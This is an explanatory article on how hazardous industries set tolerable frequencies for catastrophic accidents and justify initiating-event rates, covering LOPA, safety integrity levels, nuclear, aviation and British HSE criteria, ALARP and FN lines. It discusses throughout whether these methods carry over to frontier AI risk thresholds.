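# Setting tolerable frequencies for catastrophic AI harms and justifying initiating-event rates without a failure history

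## What a tolerable frequency is and where it enters a safety calculation

A tolerable frequency is the highest expected yearly rate that a risk criterion allows for a harm of a stated severity. Engineers in hazardous industries use it to decide whether safeguards are adequate. They estimate how often the triggering event would occur and lead to the harm despite the safeguards, and they add protection if that rate exceeds the tolerable one. Engineers have done this for fuel depots and chemical plants for decades. Developers and regulators of advanced AI now want something like it for harms such as AI-assisted biological attacks or an AI system that escapes human control, but the method is not yet developed enough to meet that demand. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls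 for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

### Risk, frequency and probability

In this kind of work, risk combines a scenario (the chain of events that leads from a trigger to a harm), its likelihood and the severity of the harm. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the usual shorthand, frequency multiplied by consequence. The product is convenient, but it treats one death a year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years as the same risk, and many people would not. The paper also describes an alternative that divides the range of severities into segments and sets a maximum frequency for each, called the tolerable frequency.

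Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency or a probability, and the two are easy to confuse. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, usually per year, and can be larger than one, while a probability has no unit and cannot exceed one. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, gives an example from a fuel terminal. An operator preparing to fill a tank opens the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, which is a probability of 0.005 per attempt. The site fills tanks 50 times a year, so the frequency of the error is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 a year. At 500 fills a year, the frequency would be 2.5 errors a year, which is too large to be a probability.

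If events arrive independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For the valve error, that is about 22% in one year and 92% in ten. For an event with a frequency of 0.0001 a year, the one-year probability is 0.0001 to several decimal places, so people who work with rare events often use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably without serious error. Doing so becomes dangerous for common events or over periods of decades.

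A second distinction is between random variation and lack of knowledge. An engineer who knows that a gauge sticks 0.1 times a year still cannot tell whether it will stick this year. This random variation remains however well she knows the rate. She may also be unsure whether the rate is 0.1, and evidence can reduce that doubt. A single number does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If she thinks rates of 0.02 and 0.18 are equally likely, her average is still 0.1, but safeguards that are ample for the first rate may be far too weak for the second.

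Analysts may also not know what a scenario could lead to. In December 2005 a fuel terminal at Buncefield, in England, exploded after a petrol tank overfilled. Until then, according to the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), analysts would have expected such an overflow to cause a flash fire or a pool fire and kill perhaps one person on the site. They had not recognised how much vapour forms when petrol cascades from the top of a tank and breaks into droplets. More years of data on sticking gauges would not have corrected this mistake, because it concerned the consequences of an overflow rather than its frequency.

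### A fuel tank that overfills

After Buncefield, a task group of British regulators and fuel companies had to decide how reliable the equipment that prevents overfilling should be. The group suggested layer of protection analysis (LOPA), according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a report from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Chambers traces the method to the 1990s, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it with Dow and other companies. Some of these companies wanted a quick way to decide which hazards needed a full risk assessment.

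LOPA begins with an initiating event, the first event in a sequence that ends in harm unless something stops it. The analyst lists the protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop the sequence alone, and assigns each layer a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The analyst then multiplies the initiating-event rate by these probabilities.

Take a petrol tank with illustrative figures. Overfilling begins 0.1 times a year, because the level gauge sticks and the pumps keep running. The first layer is a high-level alarm on a separate sensor, with an operator who responds by closing a valve. It fails 1 time in 10. The second is an automatic shut-off, which fails 1 time in 100. The rate at which petrol gets past both is

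0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

If the tolerable frequency for the resulting harm is 0.00001 a year, the estimate is ten times too high. The site needs either another independent layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10 or an equivalent improvement to its existing layers.

If each tank overflows once in 10,000 years on average, a company with 1,000 tanks should expect an overflow every ten years. This is why the unit of exposure matters as much as the number, and why the Leadership Group warns that a site with ten or more such tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk. The example is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that every overflow causes the harm. A fuller calculation multiplies the overflow frequency by the chances of ignition, of someone being nearby and of still air, in which a vapour cloud can build up.

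An event tree accounts for the full 0.1 overfillings a year. It starts from the initiating event and forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. The analyst multiplies the initiating frequency by the probability of each branch along a path. The alarm and its operator stop 0.09 overfillings a year, the shut-off stops another 0.0099, and the remaining 0.0001 get through. LOPA calculates only the last figure, for the path where both safeguards fail.

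A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the harm back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could combine to produce it. Petrol escapes only if overfilling begins AND the alarm layer fails AND the shut-off fails. An OR gate sits below "overfilling begins" because a stuck gauge is only one way for it to begin. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Fault trees take more work than LOPA, but they are worth it where layers share a component, because simply multiplying the layers' failure probabilities then gives the wrong answer.

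The OR gate is easy to forget, and an example from Chambers shows how far forgetting it can understate the risk reduction a site needs. His tank has five initiating events: a gauge that sticks (0.1 a year), an inlet valve that fails open (0.02) and three human errors (0.25 each). He multiplies the two equipment rates by 0.137, the fraction of the year during which the tank is filling. He applies the same safeguards and weather conditions to every event, except that he leaves out the alarm where the failed equipment would disable it or where he claims no credit for it. The target is 10⁻⁷ a year, because the explosion could reach the public. An analyst who considers only the worst event finds that the site must reduce the risk by a further factor of 60. All five together come to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which requires a factor of about 220. Chambers stresses that HSE endorses none of these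 inputs for use elsewhere, but he chose them to resemble studies he had reviewed over 20 years, and he had seen many that considered only one event.

### From the gap to a safety integrity level

When the missing safeguard is an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves, its specification is the highest failure probability it may have, which equals the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency with the existing layers. For the illustrative tank, that is 0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1. The inverse, 10, is the risk reduction factor.

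Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, convert this number into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508 covers safety functions in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment generally, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the range for each level for functions that act only on demand. PR electronics, an equipment vendor, publishes the matching ranges for functions that act frequently or continuously, which are measured by their rate of dangerous failures.

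| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

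The tank's gap of exactly 10 is at the lower edge of SIL 1 and, read strictly, just outside it. British guidance lets a site claim a factor of up to 10 for an instrumented safeguard that does not comply with IEC 61511. Few engineers would rely on that in a design, because if overfilling began 0.11 times a year instead of 0.1, the site would need a factor of 11, and so a SIL 1 system. The same guidance in any case sets SIL 1 as the minimum for a high-integrity system against overfilling.

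Each level covers a wide range of failure probabilities. The tank that Chambers describes needs a SIL 2 system, but a SIL 2 system with a failure probability of 0.009 would miss his target by about half. The failure probability also comes from a model. The 61508 Association calculates a risk reduction factor of 777 for one shut-off system under simple assumptions. If the calculation makes a larger allowance for sensors failing together and assumes that routine tests miss some faults, the factor for the same equipment falls to 295, which is still within SIL 2.

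These calculations cover random hardware failures, but not design errors, which are present in every copy of the system from the first day. The standards address design errors mainly through rules on how people design, operate and maintain the system, and these rules are stricter at higher SILs. A SIL therefore depends partly on the calculated likelihood of hardware failure and partly on compliance with these rules.

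### The two inputs from outside the calculation

LOPA takes the tolerable frequency and the initiating-event rate as given. The layers' failure probabilities are also inputs, but a site has some control over them. It can test a valve, time an operator's response or buy a second sensor. The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. Testing the safeguards doesn't show how often overfilling begins or how often an explosion would be tolerable.

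The required failure probability is the tolerable frequency divided by the product of the initiating-event rate and the existing layers' failure probabilities. A tenfold error in either the tolerable frequency or the initiating-event rate therefore shifts the requirement tenfold, which is the width of one safety integrity level. The same error in an existing layer's failure probability would have an equal effect.

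For a fuel tank, analysts can take equipment failure rates from records, or multiply the number of tasks in a year by the chance of error per task, as Chambers does. Under British guidance, a site may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 per year, for an ordinary control system, even if its own record looks better. The tolerable frequency comes from published criteria for accidents of a given size.

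Neither input carries over easily to AI, partly because the harm may have no natural maximum. A tank holds a known quantity of petrol, so the Leadership Group could estimate deaths by distance. It predicted almost certain death within 250 metres for anyone outside a blast-resistant building, and no deaths in a typical population beyond 400 metres. Its matrix of tolerable frequencies for single scenarios stops at 50 deaths. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so the category begins roughly where the matrix ends. Jahanian likewise assumes that the analyst can name a realistic maximum consequence. For a pandemic started with an AI system's help, the only firm maximum is the world's population, which doesn't help in choosing a limit.

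The rate raises a different difficulty, because AI systems change within months. Chambers can multiply by 50 fills a year because next year's fills will probably resemble this year's. That assumption can fail even at a fuel depot, and the Leadership Group cautions that the number or size of fills may change gradually without anyone revising the analysis. With AI, such change is normal. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describe most current AI risk models as snapshots of one attack path against one assumed defence, while attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing. Even a careful estimate of the rate for one model may be of little use for its successor.

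Some initiating events are also deliberate, and *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) notes that the constant-rate model usual in reliability work describes attacks poorly. Its derivation shows, however, that the basic multiplication does not need this model. The expected number of harms equals the expected number of initiating events times the probability that all layers fail, whatever pattern the events follow. The same calculation can therefore be used for AI, provided that probability stays the same from one event to the next. Estimating the inputs is harder. An engineer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues found near misses too poorly documented to use instead.

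## How other industries arrived at their numbers

A site that uses LOPA takes its tolerable frequency from a published criterion, but someone had to choose that figure. Regulators have defended their choices in four main ways: by comparing a new risk with the risks people already run, starting from an industry's accident record, judging what the public would accept, or weighing the cost of more safety against its benefit. Many limits rest on more than one of these approaches. Each also needs something that established industries can usually supply but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) often cannot.

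### Nuclear power and the risks people already run

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public from reactors but did not define the phrase. For two decades American regulators judged plants by conservative assumptions and never stated how much risk remained. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulators had no method for calculating the remaining risk until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both recommended that the agency explain its safety objectives better. The NRC proposed goals in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986.

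The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should leave individuals with "no significant additional risk to life and health". It quantified "significant" by comparison with the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes.

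If accidents of all kinds killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, a plant could add at most 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2,000,000 a year, to the average nearby resident's risk. The baseline comes from death records, but the Commission chose the percentage by judgement. It considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters thought 1% was more appropriate.

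Checking a plant against such an objective means modelling the whole sequence, from the first fault to the dose that a neighbour receives. The later steps are the least certain, so in 1982 the Commission also proposed a limit on an earlier step, that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had suggested the same figure in 1980. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency was much lower, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactive material. In the illustration, a plant at the core-melt limit meets the 1 in 2,000,000 objective only if a melt has less than a 1 in 200 chance of killing the average neighbour.

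The final policy of 1986 left out the core-melt figure and proposed, for further study, that large releases should occur less than once in 1,000,000 reactor-years. In 1987 the advisory committee again recommended a limit of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and added that fewer than one melt in ten should lead to a large release. The committee also kept the 1986 guideline, although a plant could meet both of these objectives and still have a large release almost once in 100,000 reactor-years, nearly ten times as often as the guideline allowed. In 1990 the Commission called such subsidiary objectives useful but saw no need to add them to the policy.

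Secondary accounts can make these numbers sound more binding than they are. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet the limits on core damage and large releases. But the NRC describes its 1986 policy statement as "not a regulation", though it says the statement influenced later regulatory decisions. Under that policy, staff may consider a comparison with the goals when making a licensing decision but may not base the decision on it alone.

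A limit of this kind needs a known baseline. AI developers can use the same baseline for deaths in general as everyone else, but the objective protects an individual near a site, and a widely used AI system has no site. If 5,000 people live near a plant and each bears an added risk of 1 in 2,000,000 a year, the expected toll is one death every 400 years. If eight billion people bear the same added risk, the expected toll is 4,000 deaths a year. The advisory committee recognized this limitation in the cancer objective, which it called an individual goal because it does not depend on the number of people affected.

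The nuclear goals also leave out deliberate harm. In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, and said it would keep them very low by other means. The same exclusion would cover AI-assisted attacks.

A second NRC goal compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity. The advisory committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant, with a target below 2. The comparison works because a kilowatt-hour is equally useful however it is generated. Some uses of AI have a similar alternative, such as a human translator or an older program, but a general-purpose model has no single alternative whose death toll could be used for comparison.

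### Aviation and the accident record

Civil aviation's best-known limit is one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition. Such a condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), the current guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

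The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such causes together. The original Concorde standard stopped there, with no figure for a single catastrophic condition. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved onerous, however, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

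10⁻⁶ per flight-hour × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

Less severe conditions have looser limits. The FAA allows about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which might kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which might injure people or significantly increase the crew's workload. The top category, "catastrophic", here means two or more deaths, so an accident that kills 300 people has the same limit as one that kills two.

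The accident record supports the result less tightly than the arithmetic suggests. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours. The article then adds the aim of improving on past performance and arrives at less than one per 10 million. The British derivation has the same limit but started from a baseline a quarter as high, so the desired improvement accounts for the fourfold difference. The figure of 100 conditions is also an assumption, and an aircraft with 500 conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have five times the total rate allowed for systems.

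An illustrative fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight-hours. Over that time, a single condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times. This agrees with the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that is not expected to occur during the total life of all aircraft of the type. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic accidents would be nine. The FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have had an acceptable service record.

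Because of those other rules, an applicant needs more than the number to show that an aircraft complies. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Setting a limit from past performance requires a mature industry with a record of accidents and their causes. Concorde had no such record when the British authority began, so the accident rate must have come from other aircraft. That was reasonable because Concorde was still an airliner. No technology similar enough to frontier AI has a record of catastrophes. Nobody can say what fraction of AI catastrophes would come from a given part of the system, and there is no agreed list of failure conditions among which to divide a total. The derivation also assumes that the existing accident rate is near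 enough to tolerable to serve as a starting point. Years without an AI catastrophe would not be enough to establish this, since they might reflect low capability or luck.

The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from its probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for the agency to define a meaningful probability for each kind. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. For some AI harms, this approach is probably a better precedent than the one-in-a-billion limit.

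### What people will accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour, or what economists call their revealed preferences. Driving, flying and smoking have measurable death rates, and Starr took those rates, set against the benefits, as evidence of the trade-offs society had accepted. He also argued that people tolerate far more risk in activities they choose than in those imposed on them.

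Starr later applied similar reasoning to reactors. In 1981, according to the NRC, he suggested an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the everyday risk people normally accept. Designers would aim much lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. The wide gap between the two would allow for errors in the estimates.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues replied to the original argument in 1978 by asking people directly about risks. Their respondents thought that many existing risks were too high, which undercuts the inference that people accept the risks they live with. Someone who drives to work may not know the death rate or may have no bus to take. Survey answers depend on what respondents know and how the researcher phrases the question, but surveys let people say that they reject the status quo, which researchers cannot learn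 from behaviour alone.

Britain's limits came out of a public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, and thought that people had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. HSE published the first version of the guidelines in 1988 and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

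That document defines a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure certain benefits, in the confidence that the risk is worth taking and that someone is controlling it properly. Individuals may still object to it. The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for people outside the workforce who must bear a risk for the sake of society. Below a lower boundary, a risk counts as broadly acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give this boundary as 1 in 1,000,000 a year for a member of the public near a British nuclear plant.

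HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". They reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. The limits therefore partly resemble Starr's method, since they mark roughly the worst risks that society has put up with. Hazards that create such high individual risks also tend to raise wider public concern, which often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limit comes into play. HSE took its limit for accidents with many deaths from ministers' judgement that the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements.

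Consent would justify a limit of this kind, and the British figures rely on a rough substitute for it. A worker has at least taken the job. The neighbour of a chemical plant may not have agreed to the risk, but can vote for the government that regulates the plant and speak at an inquiry. People harmed by an AI system may live in a country with no say over the developer. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, while AI relied mainly on private self-governance. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI. A company could survey the public before choosing its own limit, but a survey would not give it the authority to impose the risk.

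### The price of further safety

In Britain, the operator of a hazardous site must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when it is already below the upper limit. HSE's guidance for major industrial hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. HSE staff judge whether a risk is ALARP using principles that follow what the courts have required.

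Under the central British test, an operator may decline a safety measure if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would kill 100 people and happens once in 10,000 years, and that a new safeguard would make it ten times rarer. The safeguard would save an average of 0.009 lives a year, or 0.27 over 30 years. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested spending up to $5 million to avert one early death, before a further weighting for large accidents. At that rate, the safeguard's benefit is worth $1.35 million. If it cost $2 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British test would probably still require it because the cost is only about one and a half times the benefit. At $50 million, the operator would have a good case for refusing.

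Most decisions are settled without this calculation. HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates show, and finds that this controls the risk effectively in most cases. Operators need further analysis where good practice is missing or inadequate, which HSE considers particularly likely for hazards that are "new or not well studied". AI developers have less good practice to follow than operators in established industries, so they depend more on the calculation, but they also have poorer data for it.

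Cost affects where HSE sets its limits as well as how far below them an operator must reduce risk. For most new housing near a major hazard, HSE advises against planning permission if a typical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing unbuilt houses is cheap compared with altering an existing development. By the same reasoning, a regulator could set a stricter limit for an unreleased AI model than for one that hospitals and businesses already depend on, although the unreleased model's developer would point to the money spent on training it.

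In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted, for trial use, a cost-benefit guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation dose averted (a person-rem is a measure of dose summed over everyone exposed). The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By that conversion, the NRC's figure comes to $10 million per life. The NRC's advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions, and the NRC left the guideline out of its final policy in 1986.

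To apply ALARP, someone must put a monetary value on a safeguard's benefits and know what it costs. For AI, some costs are easy to find, such as the wages of a testing team or the revenue lost to a month's delay. The wider loss is harder to estimate because a general-purpose model has many uses, and a safeguard that blocks a dangerous one may also block research. Koessler and colleagues write that anyone who sets an AI risk threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how to allow for mitigation costs and how to treat uncertainty about both.

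The value of averting a catastrophe depends almost entirely on its assumed probability. A safeguard that removes a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people saves an expected 8,000 lives a year, worth $40 billion at the advisory committee's price per life. If the yearly chance was only 1 in 100,000,000, the safeguard is worth $400 million a year. An analyst who can't tell which probability is right could defend or reject nearly any expensive safeguard. The calculation also counts the end of humanity as eight billion separate deaths, and many people would consider it worse than that.

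In the top region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits unless the operator can reduce the risk, so cost-benefit analysis has no role. Outright bans are rare. One of HSE's few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so readily that employers could not reliably keep workers from breathing it. HSE is also prepared to treat an activity as unacceptable when experts think the controls are adequate but society doubts that people will always apply them. This ground for refusal does not require a frequency estimate, so a government could apply it to AI despite the missing data.

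### The limits and their units

Comparing these figures requires accounting for their units of exposure. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 catastrophic conditions each at the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, would have an accident frequency of 3 in 10,000 per year. That is three times the core-melt figure of one in 10,000 reactor-years, even though the limit per flight-hour looks far stricter. The two events also differ, since a core melt need not kill anyone.

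| What the limit applies to | Limit | Unit of exposure | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile of a US nuclear plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Person-year | Background risk |
| Cancer death among people within ten miles of a US nuclear plant | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | Person-year | Background risk |
| Large-scale core melt (NRC proposal of 1982, omitted from the 1986 policy) | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | Background risk, and what analysts can demonstrate |
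| Large release (product of the advisory committee's 1987 objectives) | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year | As for core melt |
| Large release (NRC guideline of 1986) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Reactor-year | Defence in depth |
| All catastrophic failures of aircraft systems together | 1 in 10 million | Flight-hour | Past performance |
| Each catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour | Past performance |
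| Death of a British worker, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | Person-year | Judgement of what people accept |
| Death of a member of the British public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | Person-year | Judgement of what people accept |
| Death of a resident in most new British housing near a major hazard, level above which HSE advises against building | 10 in 1,000,000 | Person-year | Acceptance, and the low cost of refusal |
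| Death of a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | Plant-year | Judgement of what people accept |

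## Scaling the limit to the severity of the harm

Most of the limits described so far apply to one kind of event, such as a core melt or the death of a neighbour. An accident at a chemical plant could kill one person or a thousand, so a criterion for it has to specify how the tolerable frequency falls as the death toll rises. Engineers usually draw this relationship as a line on a chart.

### The FN line

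The idea came from nuclear power. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought it arbitrary to judge reactors by a few chosen accidents. He proposed analysing a whole spectrum of accidents with their probabilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He drew a curve that set the largest acceptable release of radioactive iodine-131 for an accident of a given probability. The curve's slope may have been disputed from the start. In an unverified reader's comment under NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an engineer writes that he found the original curve impossible to use and persuaded Farmer, through intermediaries, to change its slope from −3/2 to −1.

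An FN line has deaths on the horizontal axis instead of releases. It limits the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people:

F(N) = C / N^a

C is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how fast the limit falls. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −a. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, calls a line with a = 1 risk neutral. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer, so the product of frequency and deaths stays constant. With a = 2, they must be 100 times rarer, and the line is risk averse.

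Britain's HSE has published a single point for such a line. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at one major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. In now-withdrawn guidance to its inspectors, HSE assumed a slope of −1 through that point, which gives C = 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01. A slope of −2 would give C = 0.0002 × 50² = 0.5. The table extends both lines and adds the Dutch line for industrial sites, 0.001 / N².

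| Deaths (N or more) | British point, a = 1 | British point, a = 2 | Dutch line, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 4 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

At a million deaths, the choice between a = 1 and a = 2 changes the British limit by a factor of 20,000. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British point, but Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012) reports that the Dutch Parliament made the societal criteria non-mandatory in the 1990s. TU Delft describes the line as a reference for local authorities, who must justify accepting a risk whether it falls above or below the line.

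A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, the TAW, proposed a rule that reproduces the exponent of 2. The expected number of deaths a year across the country, plus three standard deviations, should stay below 100β, where β is a policy factor that is smaller for risks people do not choose. Suppose each of 1,000 sites has a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the national toll is about N√(1,000p), which for rare, large accidents far exceeds the expected toll, so the expected toll can be ignored. With β = 0.03 the limit is 3, so 3N√(1,000p) = 3 and p = 0.001 / N². The square appears because the committee treated wide variation in the yearly toll as undesirable in itself. For 100 areas protected by dikes, with β = 0.1, the same method gives a limit on p of about 0.11 / N², which is 110 times looser.

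Dam-safety guidelines in the United States and Canada also use limit lines, with their own constants and slopes. The US Bureau of Reclamation draws its guidelines in segments. On its chart, a slope of −1 means the expected loss of life per year is constant.

Limit lines that look alike can apply to different quantities. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguish lines for individual accident sequences, probability densities and cumulative frequencies. An FN line is cumulative, so it counts every accident that kills N or more people. A limit on each sequence is easier to evade, because an analyst who splits one sequence into ten, each a tenth as frequent, can get all ten under the limit without making the site any safer. LOPA has the same weakness if the analyst compares each scenario separately with its tolerable frequency. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some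 methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, also warn that people mistake a limit line for a description of how likely accidents of each size are, when it shows only which risks are unacceptable.

### Extra weight for large accidents

The usual argument for a = 2 is that the public reacts more strongly to one explosion that kills 1,000 people than to 1,000 separate deaths on the road. British safety officials have accepted a version of this argument. HSE's guidance on major-hazard sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes legal advice that judgements about the cost of safeguards should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

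Large accidents can also cause harm that a death count doesn't measure. A town that loses 100 people in separate accidents over 20 years keeps its hospital and its main employer, whereas a single explosion that killed 100 could destroy both. In the slides *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj, a Swiss-based risk consultant, asks whether aversion to large accidents is really a stand-in for such indirect consequences.

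If the exponent is used to stand in for indirect harm, the implied harm can be absurdly large. Høj points out that a line with exponent a counts an accident with n deaths as n^a deaths. He values one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a = 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 billion francs. With a = 2, it counts as 7 trillion, nearly all of which would have to represent indirect harm. With a = 3, the figure is 7,000 trillion, while Høj puts the world's yearly output below 100 trillion. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences and adding them to the deaths instead.

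Aversion to large accidents can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two safeguards. The first prevents ten separate deaths a year, and the second removes a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that an accident kills 100 people. The second saves one life a year on average. If each accident counts as the square of its death toll, the first safeguard scores 10 and the second scores 0.01 × 100² = 100. The regulator would choose the second and save nine fewer people a year on average.

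HSE's withdrawn guidance moved away from explicit aversion because researchers had questioned it. Inspectors were to rely on the potential loss of life, the expected number of deaths a year. They could still apply some caution through the gross disproportion test, for which the guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit. By comparison, a = 2 multiplies the weight of each death in a 1,000-death accident by 1,000.

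Høj's advice works best when analysts know what the indirect consequences would be. For a severe pandemic or a long power grid failure, those consequences may be the least certain part of the estimate, and a steeper line would at least err on the side of caution. The exponent would then be a guess about unmodelled harm, and whoever sets the limit should say so.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

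A more basic criticism of FN lines, whatever their slope, is that they can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent judgements (Evans and Verlander, 1997, *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*).

To judge a site, an analyst plots its FN curve, which shows the estimated frequency of accidents with N or more deaths for every N. The site passes if the whole curve stays on or below the limit line. Its score is therefore the highest ratio of estimated to permitted frequency anywhere on the curve, and a score of 1 is just tolerable.

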